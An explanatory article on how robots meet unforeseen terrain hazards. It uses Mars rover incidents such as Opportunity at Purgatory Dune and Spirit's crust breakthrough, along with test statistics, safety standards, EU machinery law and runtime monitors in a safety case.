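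Spirit and Opportunity didn't have enough computing power to run every check all the time. Their processors ran at 20 MHz, and a single slip measurement by visual odometry took nearly three minutes.

| Driving mode | Looks for obstacles ahead | Measures slip | Speed (m/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | up to 124 |
| Autonomous navigation | Yes | No | 10–36 |
| Visual odometry | No | Yes | up to 10 |
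| Both | Yes | Yes | 6 |

A rover usually had 1.5 to 2 hours to drive each sol. In two hours it could cover 248 m blind but only 12 m with both kinds of check, so operators had to decide in advance which ground was safe enough for blind driving.

### Purgatory Dune, 2005

The rule that might have protected Opportunity came from an accident on sol 339 of Spirit's mission, when a potato-sized rock jammed in Spirit's right rear wheel and stalled it. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that rocks of this size had not been a hazard before. Spirit took a week to get rid of the rock.

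The hollow wheels can scoop up rocks when they slip and dig in, so the drivers began using visual odometry to check occasionally for slip. Visual odometry had been optional in the mission's original plans.

The drivers first set the slip limit at about 40%, which was too sensitive in hills where slip often reached 50%. They later let the rover continue until slip was close to 100%. On sol 454, Spirit stopped after measuring more than 90% slip. Its wheels had already sunk by nearly their 12.5 cm radius, and several rocks were about to fall into them. The limit stopped the rover in time, but a slightly later stop might have led to another jam. The operators backed Spirit out and found a different route up the hill.

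About two weeks later, on 26 April 2005, Opportunity began a 90 m blind drive across a sandy plain elsewhere on Mars. After nearly 40 m, its wheels began to slip (*Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout*, 2005). The obstacle was a ripple of sand about a third of a metre high and 2.5 m wide. The wheels kept turning for at least 24 minutes, enough to drive another 50 m, but the rover stayed in almost the same place. The wheels sank more than 10 cm, according to *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers.

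Opportunity could have measured its slip, but the drive didn't include a slip check. The wheel encoders counted rotations whether or not the rover moved, and none of the other limits ended the drive before the wheels had turned the full distance. The drive needed a slip check because changing the limits on tilt or suspension might not have stopped the wheels.

The operators had left slip out because the rover had already crossed hundreds of metres of similar ripples without trouble. "There was something different about this dune that got us," the mission's lead scientist, Steve Squyres, said in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*. A novelty detector would have treated the ripples as safe for much the same reason.

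Opportunity needed 39 sols to get out of the dune. After every 2 m of commanded driving, the rover used visual odometry to check whether it had moved. If it had moved only slightly, it kept turning its wheels. If it had moved substantially or the measurement failed, it stopped so that the operators could assess the situation. JPL's *Slow Progress in Dune (Right Front Wheel)* reports that over eight drives the rover moved 26 cm while its wheels turned far enough to cover 46 m, a slip of 99.4%.

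Afterwards the operators limited blind driving on sand, at first to 5 m at a time. After each blind segment, the rover drove another 20 cm with visual odometry and stopped if it made too little progress. At Purgatory, this rule would have ended the drive after the wheels had spun for about 5 m instead of 50 m. The checks slowed the rover to an average of less than half its blind speed, because five metres of blind driving takes about 2.4 minutes and each check took nearly three more.

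The new rule soon stopped several drives. In June 2005, Opportunity tried to move 25 cm but advanced only 17.1 cm. According to Mars Daily, this was 32% slip, above the 30% limit, so the rover did not attempt the next movement. On sol 603, with the limit at 40%, it stopped after measuring 44.5% slip. Maimone and colleagues say stops like these let the rover resume after one sol instead of 39.

### When the slip measurement fails

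A slip check also needs distinctive points for the cameras to track. The software often found too few on smooth sand, but the rover's wheel tracks usually supplied enough. Opportunity's visual odometry produced an estimate in 828 of 875 attempts, or 95%.

If failures were independent, a drive with 20 such measurements would still have a 67% chance of at least one failure, so stopping the rover at every failure would end most such drives early. The software therefore let operators choose how many failures to accept, although each accepted failure could let the wheels dig a little longer before anyone noticed. Failures probably cluster on smooth sand, where the measurement matters most.

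Opportunity got stuck again on 28 May 2006, when, according to JPL, its wheels became partly embedded in a ripple called Jammerbugt at the end of a drive. *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reports that by 3 June the rover had made very little progress after almost 24 m of wheel spin. That total may include the first attempts to get out, so it doesn't show how quickly the rover stopped. Squyres told The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* that the situation was "not as bad" as Purgatory, and the rover got out in six sols. The new caution may have helped, but two ripples are too few to separate its effect from differences in the sand.

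### Spirit breaks through a crust, 2009

The accident that permanently trapped Spirit closely resembles the hillside example. In April 2009, the rover broke through a thin, poorly cemented crust and sank into loose soil, according to *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2018).

Spirit could map the surface with its cameras and measure slip, but it could not measure the strength of the crust or the soil beneath it. Maimone and colleagues had already noted that the rovers could not detect non-geometric hazards, such as slippery sand, on their own. A stricter slip limit could at most have stopped the wheels from digging further after the crust gave way. Spirit also had fewer ways to free itself because its right front wheel had stopped working three years earlier.

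A ground temperature sensor might have helped, since it measures something that an ordinary camera doesn't. Loose and well-cemented soils warm and cool at different rates, a difference measured as thermal inertia. In their 2018 review, Lamarre and Kelly describe a method by Cunningham and colleagues that uses Curiosity's ground temperature sensor to sort sand into high and low thermal inertia, with a separate curve of slip against slope for each. The method predicted slip more accurately than a single curve based on slope alone. It hasn't been shown to detect a thin crust over loose soil, and such a crust might warm and cool like solid ground.

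Engineers are also still working on what a rover should do after it sinks. *Escape Without a Recipe* (2026) trains a simulated six-wheeled rover to free itself from loose soil. One neural network uses recent motion to estimate whether the rover is driving normally, sinking or trapped, and a second uses these estimates to control the wheels 25 times a second. The simulator supplies the true speed of each wheel over the ground, but a real rover would have to estimate it. Spirit and Opportunity took nearly three minutes to make one comparable measurement.

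### Curiosity swaps sharp rocks for sand

Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had better wheels for mixed terrain than earlier Mars rovers, but its designers had not meant it to drive over sharp rocks fixed in the ground. Early in the mission, these wind-eroded rocks repeatedly punctured its wheels.

A rock can puncture a thin metal wheel while tilt, slip and motor current all stay within their normal ranges. The terrain map may not show the hazard either, because a rock low enough to count as passable can still be sharp enough to do damage. This hazard was unknown, and no limit on the existing readings would reliably have caught it.

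The sharp rocks were too small to show up in images from orbit, but Lamarre and Kelly report that operators linked the damage to particular geological units, which did appear on maps made from those images. The operators could then route Curiosity around such areas. Engineers also built a planning tool that sorted each pixel of the rover's camera images into one of five terrain types, to help people on Earth find the sharp rocks.

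These changes sent the rover onto sand more often, because soft ground spreads the load on the wheels. Curiosity crossed its first large ripples successfully. On sol 709, it started across a ripple field called Hidden Valley and slipped more than it had on earlier ripples. It needed a few sols to return to the entrance, and the operators decided to avoid large ripple fields from then on.

This time the rover could measure slip, but its operators had expected the wrong range of readings. They planned drives using curves of slip against slope from experiments on Earth. When researchers later compared these curves with thousands of slip events on Mars, they found small differences for most kinds of ground but dramatic ones for sand. A slip limit can still stop a rover when the forecast is wrong, but by then the rover is already in the sand and has to drive back across it.

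The episode also shows that a remedy for one unknown hazard can increase exposure to another. A robot that avoids sharp rocks has to drive on other ground, which its operators may know less about.

### What operators could repair from Earth

These accidents differ in how easily anyone could prevent a repeat. Biesiadecki and colleagues estimate that new command sequences take a day to a week to prepare, while changing the onboard software takes months to a year. Engineers cannot add sensors after launch.

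The operators could add the missing slip check with tools that Opportunity already had. They could also tighten a limit that was too loose, such as the distance a rover drives between slip checks, by changing a number in the commands for the next drive. For Hidden Valley, they needed better slip forecasts, which required more data from Mars. For a crust or a sharp rock, they had no suitable reading to set a limit on, so they had to avoid ground that looked like the site of the accident.

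When operators can't write a rule about a sensor, they can instead draw a keep-out zone on the map, and the rover stops if visual odometry shows that it has slid too close. Opportunity used this method in Endurance Crater, where it spent weeks on loose sand uphill of a 1.5 m long rock called Wopmay. It correctly stopped several drives as it slid towards the rock. But one of its wheels stalled against another rock hidden under the sand, which nobody could have marked on the map.

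Such a zone covers only what a person has noticed. It still protected Opportunity from a danger that the terrain map would not have shown, because the danger came from the sand and the rock being one uphill of the other, rather than from either alone.

### Perseverance and a map learned from slip

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has driven most of its route autonomously using its navigation software, ENav. This is good evidence that terrain mapping works over long distances, but people still choose the general route. Early in the mission, they sent the rover around a rugged area called Séítah. The detour was twice as long as the direct route, but they expected it to be faster because the software had already driven well on similar ground. The rover's autonomous driving record therefore comes partly from terrain that people chose to suit the software.

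*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) gives two recent examples of surprises on Mars. The first rock that Perseverance tried to sample crumbled to powder, and a probe on the InSight lander failed to dig to its planned depth, probably because the soil held together less than expected. In both cases, the tool's designers had misjudged the strength of the material.

ENav, like the software on the earlier rovers, assesses ground mainly by its shape. In September 2026, Chiu and colleagues published a way to include slip in that assessment. Their dataset covers about 500 sols, 45 km of driving and 43,000 images, with a pair of images for each metre and sensor readings about eight times a second.

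Researchers matched each patch of ground in the images with the slip the rover measured when it later drove over that patch. Because high slip was rare, they first trained a network to rank patches by slip instead of predicting a value directly. The network also learned to separate driven ground from rocks and ripples that the operators or ENav had avoided. A second training goal linked each patch to the rover's tilt, suspension angles and acceleration during the crossing.

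A small additional network then predicts three values of slip for each pixel. Actual slip should fall below q₁₀ in 10% of cases, below q₅₀ in half and below q₉₀ in 90%. The cost of crossing that spot is

cost = max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

Suppose the three values for a patch of bedrock are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The spread is 0.06 and the median is 0.05, so the cost is 0.06. For an unusual patch of sand with values of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.60, the cost is the spread, 0.55, even though the median predicted slip is modest. The planner can then avoid a place either because the predicted slip is high or because the prediction is uncertain.

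That helps on unfamiliar ground only if the network outputs high uncertainty, which it may not do for a crust that looks like firm soil.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 35 sols they had kept out of training. They counted a pixel as unsafe if its slip was in the top tenth or it showed a protruding rock.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, uncertainty and other sensor data | 0.874 | 0.758 |
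| Strongest earlier method | 0.816 | 0.602 |

F1 weights precision and recall equally. The new method's precision was 0.835 and its recall was 0.695, so it missed about 30% of the unsafe pixels. A planner can still avoid a ripple if the method flags only part of it, but the method might miss a small patch of soft sand completely.

The test also gives little evidence of how well the network detects ground as dangerous as Purgatory. The top tenth of slip on an ordinary drive can be quite mild, and one dune that the researchers present as a successful detection reached a slip of only 0.3. The AUROC also combines slippery ground with rocks, many of which the existing terrain map would find anyway. The rank correlation between predicted and measured slip is a better measure of what the network adds. It was 0.721, but fell to 0.316 when the researchers removed the training goal that used the other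 sensors.

Another problem is that the network learns to treat the ripples Perseverance avoided as different from the ground it drove on, even though the rover never measured how slippery those ripples were. The network therefore reproduces the operators' and ENav's decisions to avoid the ripples, whether or not those decisions were justified.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on a rover on Earth with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. The rover found its way around several boulders, although the network's slip training had used only Martian images. They don't report the number of runs or failures. The ground was mostly flat and the obstacles were large rocks, so the test showed that the network can work with ENav but not that it helps a rover avoid soft sand. The network also ran on a separate graphics computer because the one on the rover was too slow.

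Engineers would still have to set some values by hand. The modified software stops the rover before it enters a cell whose average predicted hazard is above a maximum, and it assigns a default hazard to cells the rover hasn't seen. If that default is too low, the rover will treat unseen ground as safe, and if it is too high, the rover may not enter new areas at all.

### Counts from robots on Earth

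Robots on Earth fail much more often per kilometre than the Mars rover Opportunity did. Kirdwichai and Tarapore's small four-legged robot became trapped about once every 25 m in woodland. Bonilla and colleagues compared four navigation models on a wheeled robot, which needed 21 human interventions in about 4.4 km, or one every 210 m. Opportunity became embedded at Purgatory and Jammerbugt, or about once every 23 km.

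The comparison is very rough, because a vine around a leg is a smaller problem than a wheel buried in sand, and the two projects on Earth were research runs instead of routine service. Opportunity also had far more help from its operators, who often spent two to four hours planning a drive of just over 100 m and early in the mission could spend ten hours on 20 to 40 m.

Robots that people can easily rescue therefore provide examples much faster. At these rates, a robot would have to drive about 2.5 km in the woodland to collect 100 entrapments, but about 2,300 km on Mars, which is 50 times the total distance Opportunity drove. However, the woodland examples, while very informative about vines and fallen branches, will reveal very little about dry sand in low gravity.

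Tests on Earth can also simplify the hazards. Azkarate and colleagues tested their prototype on gravel, ripples and craters near the European Space Agency's research centre in the Netherlands. The course was fairly easy, so they added tens of cardboard rocks. Cardboard rocks are useful for testing detection and detours because a robot can hit them without damage, but engineers can't learn from them that some real rocks puncture wheels.

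### Near misses and lucky escapes

Service records show failures but seldom near-failures. Before it got stuck at Purgatory, Opportunity had crossed many ripples, often without measuring its slip, and every crossing was recorded as a success. Some of those ripples may have nearly trapped the rover, and knowing this would have helped its operators. After they introduced slip checks, the record at least showed when a crossing had 25% slip.

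Weak crusts that hold under a rover leave even less evidence than crusts that break. If Spirit drove over other weak crusts before the one that broke, its readings there may have looked like readings from solid ground.

Stops are hard to interpret because they prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened if the rover had kept driving. When Opportunity stopped at 32% slip with a limit of 30%, it might have been about to dig itself in or to reach firmer sand. Other evidence only occasionally settles the question, as when Spirit's cameras showed the rocks beside its wheels on sol 454. Counting every stop as a successful detection therefore makes a rule look more effective than it is.

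The drawbacks of caution are also easy to overlook. Lamarre and Kelly point out that operators tend to choose conservative limits on tilt, slip and motor current, which can slow a mission down. Planners had expected Curiosity to drive 18 km in its first 687 sols, but it had covered less than 12.9 km by sol 1,237. Science stops, wheel damage and communication schedules all contributed, so we can't tell from this shortfall how much the safety limits slowed the rover.

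The Curiosity and Perseverance teams also receive only the readings they have told the rover to send back, as Lamarre and Kelly note in their 2024 paper. Data showing a brief rise in motor current that stayed under its limit might never reach Earth unless someone had requested it. A rover could report how close each reading came to its limit during a drive, which would take only a few numbers. This would record near misses that affect a sensor, but would miss others, such as driving over a weak crust that held.

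## What testing can show about hazards nobody has met

Few robots build up a record as long as Opportunity's. More often, somebody has to decide after a few months of trials whether a robot is safe enough to use, and those trials may have produced no accidents. Statistical methods can still put an upper limit on the accident rate, and they can use a log of past incidents to estimate how often new kinds will occur. Both calculations assume that future conditions will resemble past ones.

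### Operation without harm

If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is

P = e^(−λT)

Setting P to 5% gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

λ_max = 3/T

After 1,000 hours without a harmful event, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003 events an hour, or one every 333 hours. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harmful events in that time would have been less than 5%.

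If a robot runs for 1,000 hours without hurting anyone, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful events is about 0.003 an hour. At that rate, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would hurt someone every two months, and the test can't rule this out. Lowering the bound to one event in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a harmful event, or 34 years for one robot running day and night. A hundred robots could do it in 125 days, but they would mostly repeat the same test if they all worked on the same hillside.

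The operators also have to decide beforehand when to start counting. If they count from the last accident, the record will always show no accidents. An accident in the first 1,000 hours should instead raise the bound to about 0.0047 an hour. Counting hours from before a software update assumes that the update added no new danger.

### Why a new site breaks the bound

Suppose the hillside robot spent its 1,000 hours on slopes without cavities and then moves to a valley with one weak crust for every 20 km of its route. If it averages 1 km an hour, it will break through about once every 20 hours, or 0.05 times an hour, which is 17 times the bound. The bound was correct for the old slopes, but the data from them could not have shown that it would fail in the valley. Heavy rain could also make the bound fail on the old slopes.

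When sites differ this much, it makes more sense to count sites than hours. Suppose the robot visits n sites, chosen at random from those where it might work, and comes to no harm at any of them. For another visit of the same length to a random site, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 hours at each of ten sites, the upper bound is 26%. With all 1,000 hours at one site, it is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 sites. But developers rarely choose sites at random, and they tend to test at sites that are easy to reach and where they expect the robot to cope.

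### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

If a robot has had incidents, the log can show how much remains to be discovered. Suppose it lists 50 incidents, and 12 of them are of types that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

(types seen exactly once) / (all incidents) = 12/50 = 24%

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Removing one incident from the log at random shows why it works. There is a 24% chance that the incident is one of the 12 whose type doesn't appear among the other 49, and it would then have surprised someone who had seen only those 49.

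This reasoning holds only if incidents are independent and the mix of hazards stays the same, so it also fails at a new site. Operators must log familiar types of incident as consistently as new ones, because reporting only the surprising ones would make the estimate too high. With 50 incidents, the estimate is rough, since chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 single cases, giving 16% or 32%.

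The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If an engineer groups the 12 single cases into four broader types of three incidents each, the estimate drops to zero, even though the robot and the ground haven't changed. Treating every incident as its own type raises it to 100%. A sensible rule is to give two incidents the same type only if the same remedy would have prevented both, and to fix that rule before reading the log.

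When there are many rare types of incident, the chance that the next incident is of a new type can stay high for a long time. The table gives the expected chance if a few common types cause 80% of incidents and many equally rare types share the remaining 20%.

| Incidents logged | 100 rare types | 1,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 20% |
| 500 | 7% | 18% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | 7% |

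With 1,000 rare types, ten times as many incidents barely changes the figure. Each new discovery removes only 0.02% of future incidents.

The estimate is a share of incidents, so designers need the incident rate as well. At one incident every 100 hours, a 24% share means a new type of incident about every 417 hours. If designers fix the common problems, the share of new types will rise even though the robot is getting safer. The estimate also doesn't indicate how severe a new type will be.

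### Two standards for what remains unknown

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with harm that can occur when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't make out a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The hillside robot has equivalents of all four combinations:

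| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Gentle slope of dry grass | Slope steep enough to overturn the robot |
| Unknown | Unfamiliar moss that bears the robot's weight | Crust over a cavity |

Developers test the known unsafe scenarios directly and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown ones through, for example, long drives and randomly varied simulations. Once they find one, they can design for it. They then argue that the scenarios they haven't found are rare enough. The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate could both support this argument, with the limitations described above.

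ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so a hillside robot can't formally comply with it, but its designers can borrow the method. The method is harder to apply off-road because one hillside may provide little information about the next. Cars share roads, signs and traffic rules, and a manufacturer can collect data from millions of kilometres of driving on them.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, is also mainly about self-driving road vehicles, though it covers "autonomous products" more broadly. It first appeared in 2020 and reached a third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a particular design or number of test kilometres. It also calls for developers to keep checking the claims in that case after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators.

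For example, the developers might claim in the hillside robot's safety case that a wheel breaks through the ground at most once in 1,000 hours. If this happens three times in the first 500 hours, the claim is doubtful, because even at the maximum claimed rate the chance of three or more was only 1.4%. The developers can see this before they know what is causing the collapses. However, the ground has to give way several times first, so monitoring in service mostly protects later robots and later journeys.

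### What European law asks of mobile robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding law. Its safety requirements apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists amendments up to late July 2026, none of which delays this date.

The Regulation covers machinery in general, including robot mowers, as Heute's *Mähroboter* notes. But it excludes many of the robots that work in unfamiliar surroundings, such as military machines, research machines for temporary laboratory use, and household appliances covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules. For aircraft, aviation law takes precedence where it covers the same safety requirements.

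Depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed and protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both. Its brakes must work in all the ground and slope conditions the manufacturer has allowed for. Neither requirement clearly covers a crust over a cavity, which is not an obstacle in the usual sense.

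A requirement that comes closer applies where a remote supervisor is relevant. The machine must alert that person to "unforeseen or dangerous situations present or impending" that need intervention. It may operate only while this supervisory function is active, so a robot that loses its link in a tunnel would have to stop. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device.

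The Regulation doesn't specify how a machine should recognise an unforeseen situation or how many such situations it may miss. Its detailed requirements apply only to hazards that exist in the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations. Piping might count as foreseeable because soil scientists know about it, but a hazard that nobody has recognised is harder to fit within that wording.

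Learned monitors face further conditions. The Regulation requires a special assessment procedure for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), this means an outside body must certify any machinery that uses machine learning for safety. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the requirement covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. Machines also may not change their own safety settings if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, which restricts monitors that adjust their thresholds on new terrain.

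The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the general AI Act. The European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that, until then, machinery has no equivalent legal duties specific to AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general safety requirements still apply in full. These include the duty to alert a supervisor, which therefore does not depend on the later rules.

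### Do older standards need a list of faults?

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) argues that the older standards for machines, including ISO 12100, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, don't suit robots that rely on machine learning. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, says these standards assume engineers can fully specify a machine's behaviour at design time, list its possible faults and validate it once.

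His examples come from an analysis of a warehouse robot. In one, 15 people and 8 robots crowd into the same scene, and the robot's total delay rises to 116 ms, above its 100 ms target, although every component meets its specification. In another, the robot's vision system fails to recognise workers in yellow vests because they differ from its training data. No component has failed in either case, so a method that works through component failures one by one could easily miss both.

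Negri is right about such methods, but his description of the standards is too sweeping. IEC 61508, for example, also covers operation, maintenance and later modification, so it doesn't treat validation as a one-time task.

Defenders of these standards can also reply that many of their protections limit energy, speed or force regardless of why the robot misbehaves. A 50 kg robot has 100 J of kinetic energy at 2 m/s and about 6 J at 0.5 m/s. If its motors can't push it faster than 0.5 m/s on level ground, that limit holds whether a collision results from a software bug, an unfamiliar vest or something nobody has thought of. Negri's own proposal uses the same principle, because his supervisor program slows the robot to 0.5 m/s when its input looks unfamiliar.

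The reply is weaker outdoors, where much of the dangerous energy comes from the surroundings. If the same robot falls 3 m off a bank, it hits the ground with about 1,500 J, however slowly it was moving when the edge gave way. Older standards therefore protect people well against unknown causes of a known kind of harm, such as a blow from the robot, but less well against harm the robot triggers in its surroundings.

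Negri's supervisor has not yet run in a pilot. He plans a 30-day pilot with ten robots, followed by a six-month trial with 120. If neither produced a harmful event, the pilot's 7,200 robot-hours would give an upper bound of one event per 2,400 hours, and the longer trial's roughly 526,000 robot-hours would give a bound of one per 175,000 hours. Negri has fleets of over a million robots in mind. At the longer trial's upper bound, a million robots running continuously would cause almost six harmful events an hour. Trials of this size can find problems, but they can't show that a fleet that large is safe.

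### What a monitor adds to a safety case

A safety case holds only for stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues note that a robot outside this domain loses the assurances that depend on it, and that recognising this in a complex environment requires monitoring. If the soil at the new site in the valley looks different or makes the wheels slip more, a monitor can warn the operators that their 1,000 clean hours may no longer apply. It can't warn them if the valley differs only below the surface.

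A monitor can also lower the rate of harm. If r is the rate at which the robot meets hazards that would harm someone without a monitor, m the share that the monitor misses and f the share of alarms after which the fallback fails, then

rate of harm = r · [m + (1 − m) · f]

Suppose the robot meets one such hazard every 100 hours, and 24% are of new types, as in the log above. For known types, the monitor misses 5% of hazards and the fallback fails 2% of the time. If the monitor misses every hazard of a new type, the rate of harm is 0.0029 an hour, and new types cause 82% of it. Detecting every known hazard would lower the rate only to about 0.0026, whereas detecting half of the new ones would lower it to 0.0017.

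The share of new types of hazard that the monitor misses matters most and is the hardest number to measure. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors may do well on the kinds of unfamiliar data used to develop them but poorly on other kinds. In a cautious safety case, engineers would assume that the monitor misses every new type of hazard and check whether the robot is still acceptably safe. That assumption may be too strict for a tilt limit, but it is reasonable for a camera-based detector.

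Developers can get some evidence about how a monitor handles unanticipated hazards by leaving out one type of hazard at a time while they train and tune it, then testing it on that type. If the monitor detects 30 out of 30 types this way, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of types it misses is 9.5%. The bound holds only if future types resemble a random draw from the same source as the 30. The developers also had to know about all 30 types to run the test.

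Testing also needs to show that the monitor will work when the rest of the robot fails. Suppose the robot's planner misjudges one stretch of ground in 1,000, and the monitor misses one bad stretch in ten. If the errors are independent, both fail on one stretch in 10,000. If they use the same camera and the same pretrained network, the monitor may miss the same stretches that the planner misjudges, so both would fail on one in 1,000. Conformal calibration limits false alarms on familiar ground, so it doesn't help here.

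A safety case also has to cover the monitor's speed and side effects. Negri's draft allows up to 2 s between detecting unfamiliar input and ordering the robot to slow down. A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel 4 m in that time. The draft also requires that fewer than 2% of interventions create a new hazard. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the developers would need 149 interventions in a row without a new hazard. If real alarms are rare, the developers will have to stage most of those interventions.

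The monitor's log could supply the clean hours and incident types that the estimates above require. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the European Union requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But under the Regulation, these records may be used only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. Manufacturers who want to learn from rare hazards will have to keep their records longer and pool them, because a hazard that appears once in each of ten companies' logs will look like an isolated accident to each company.
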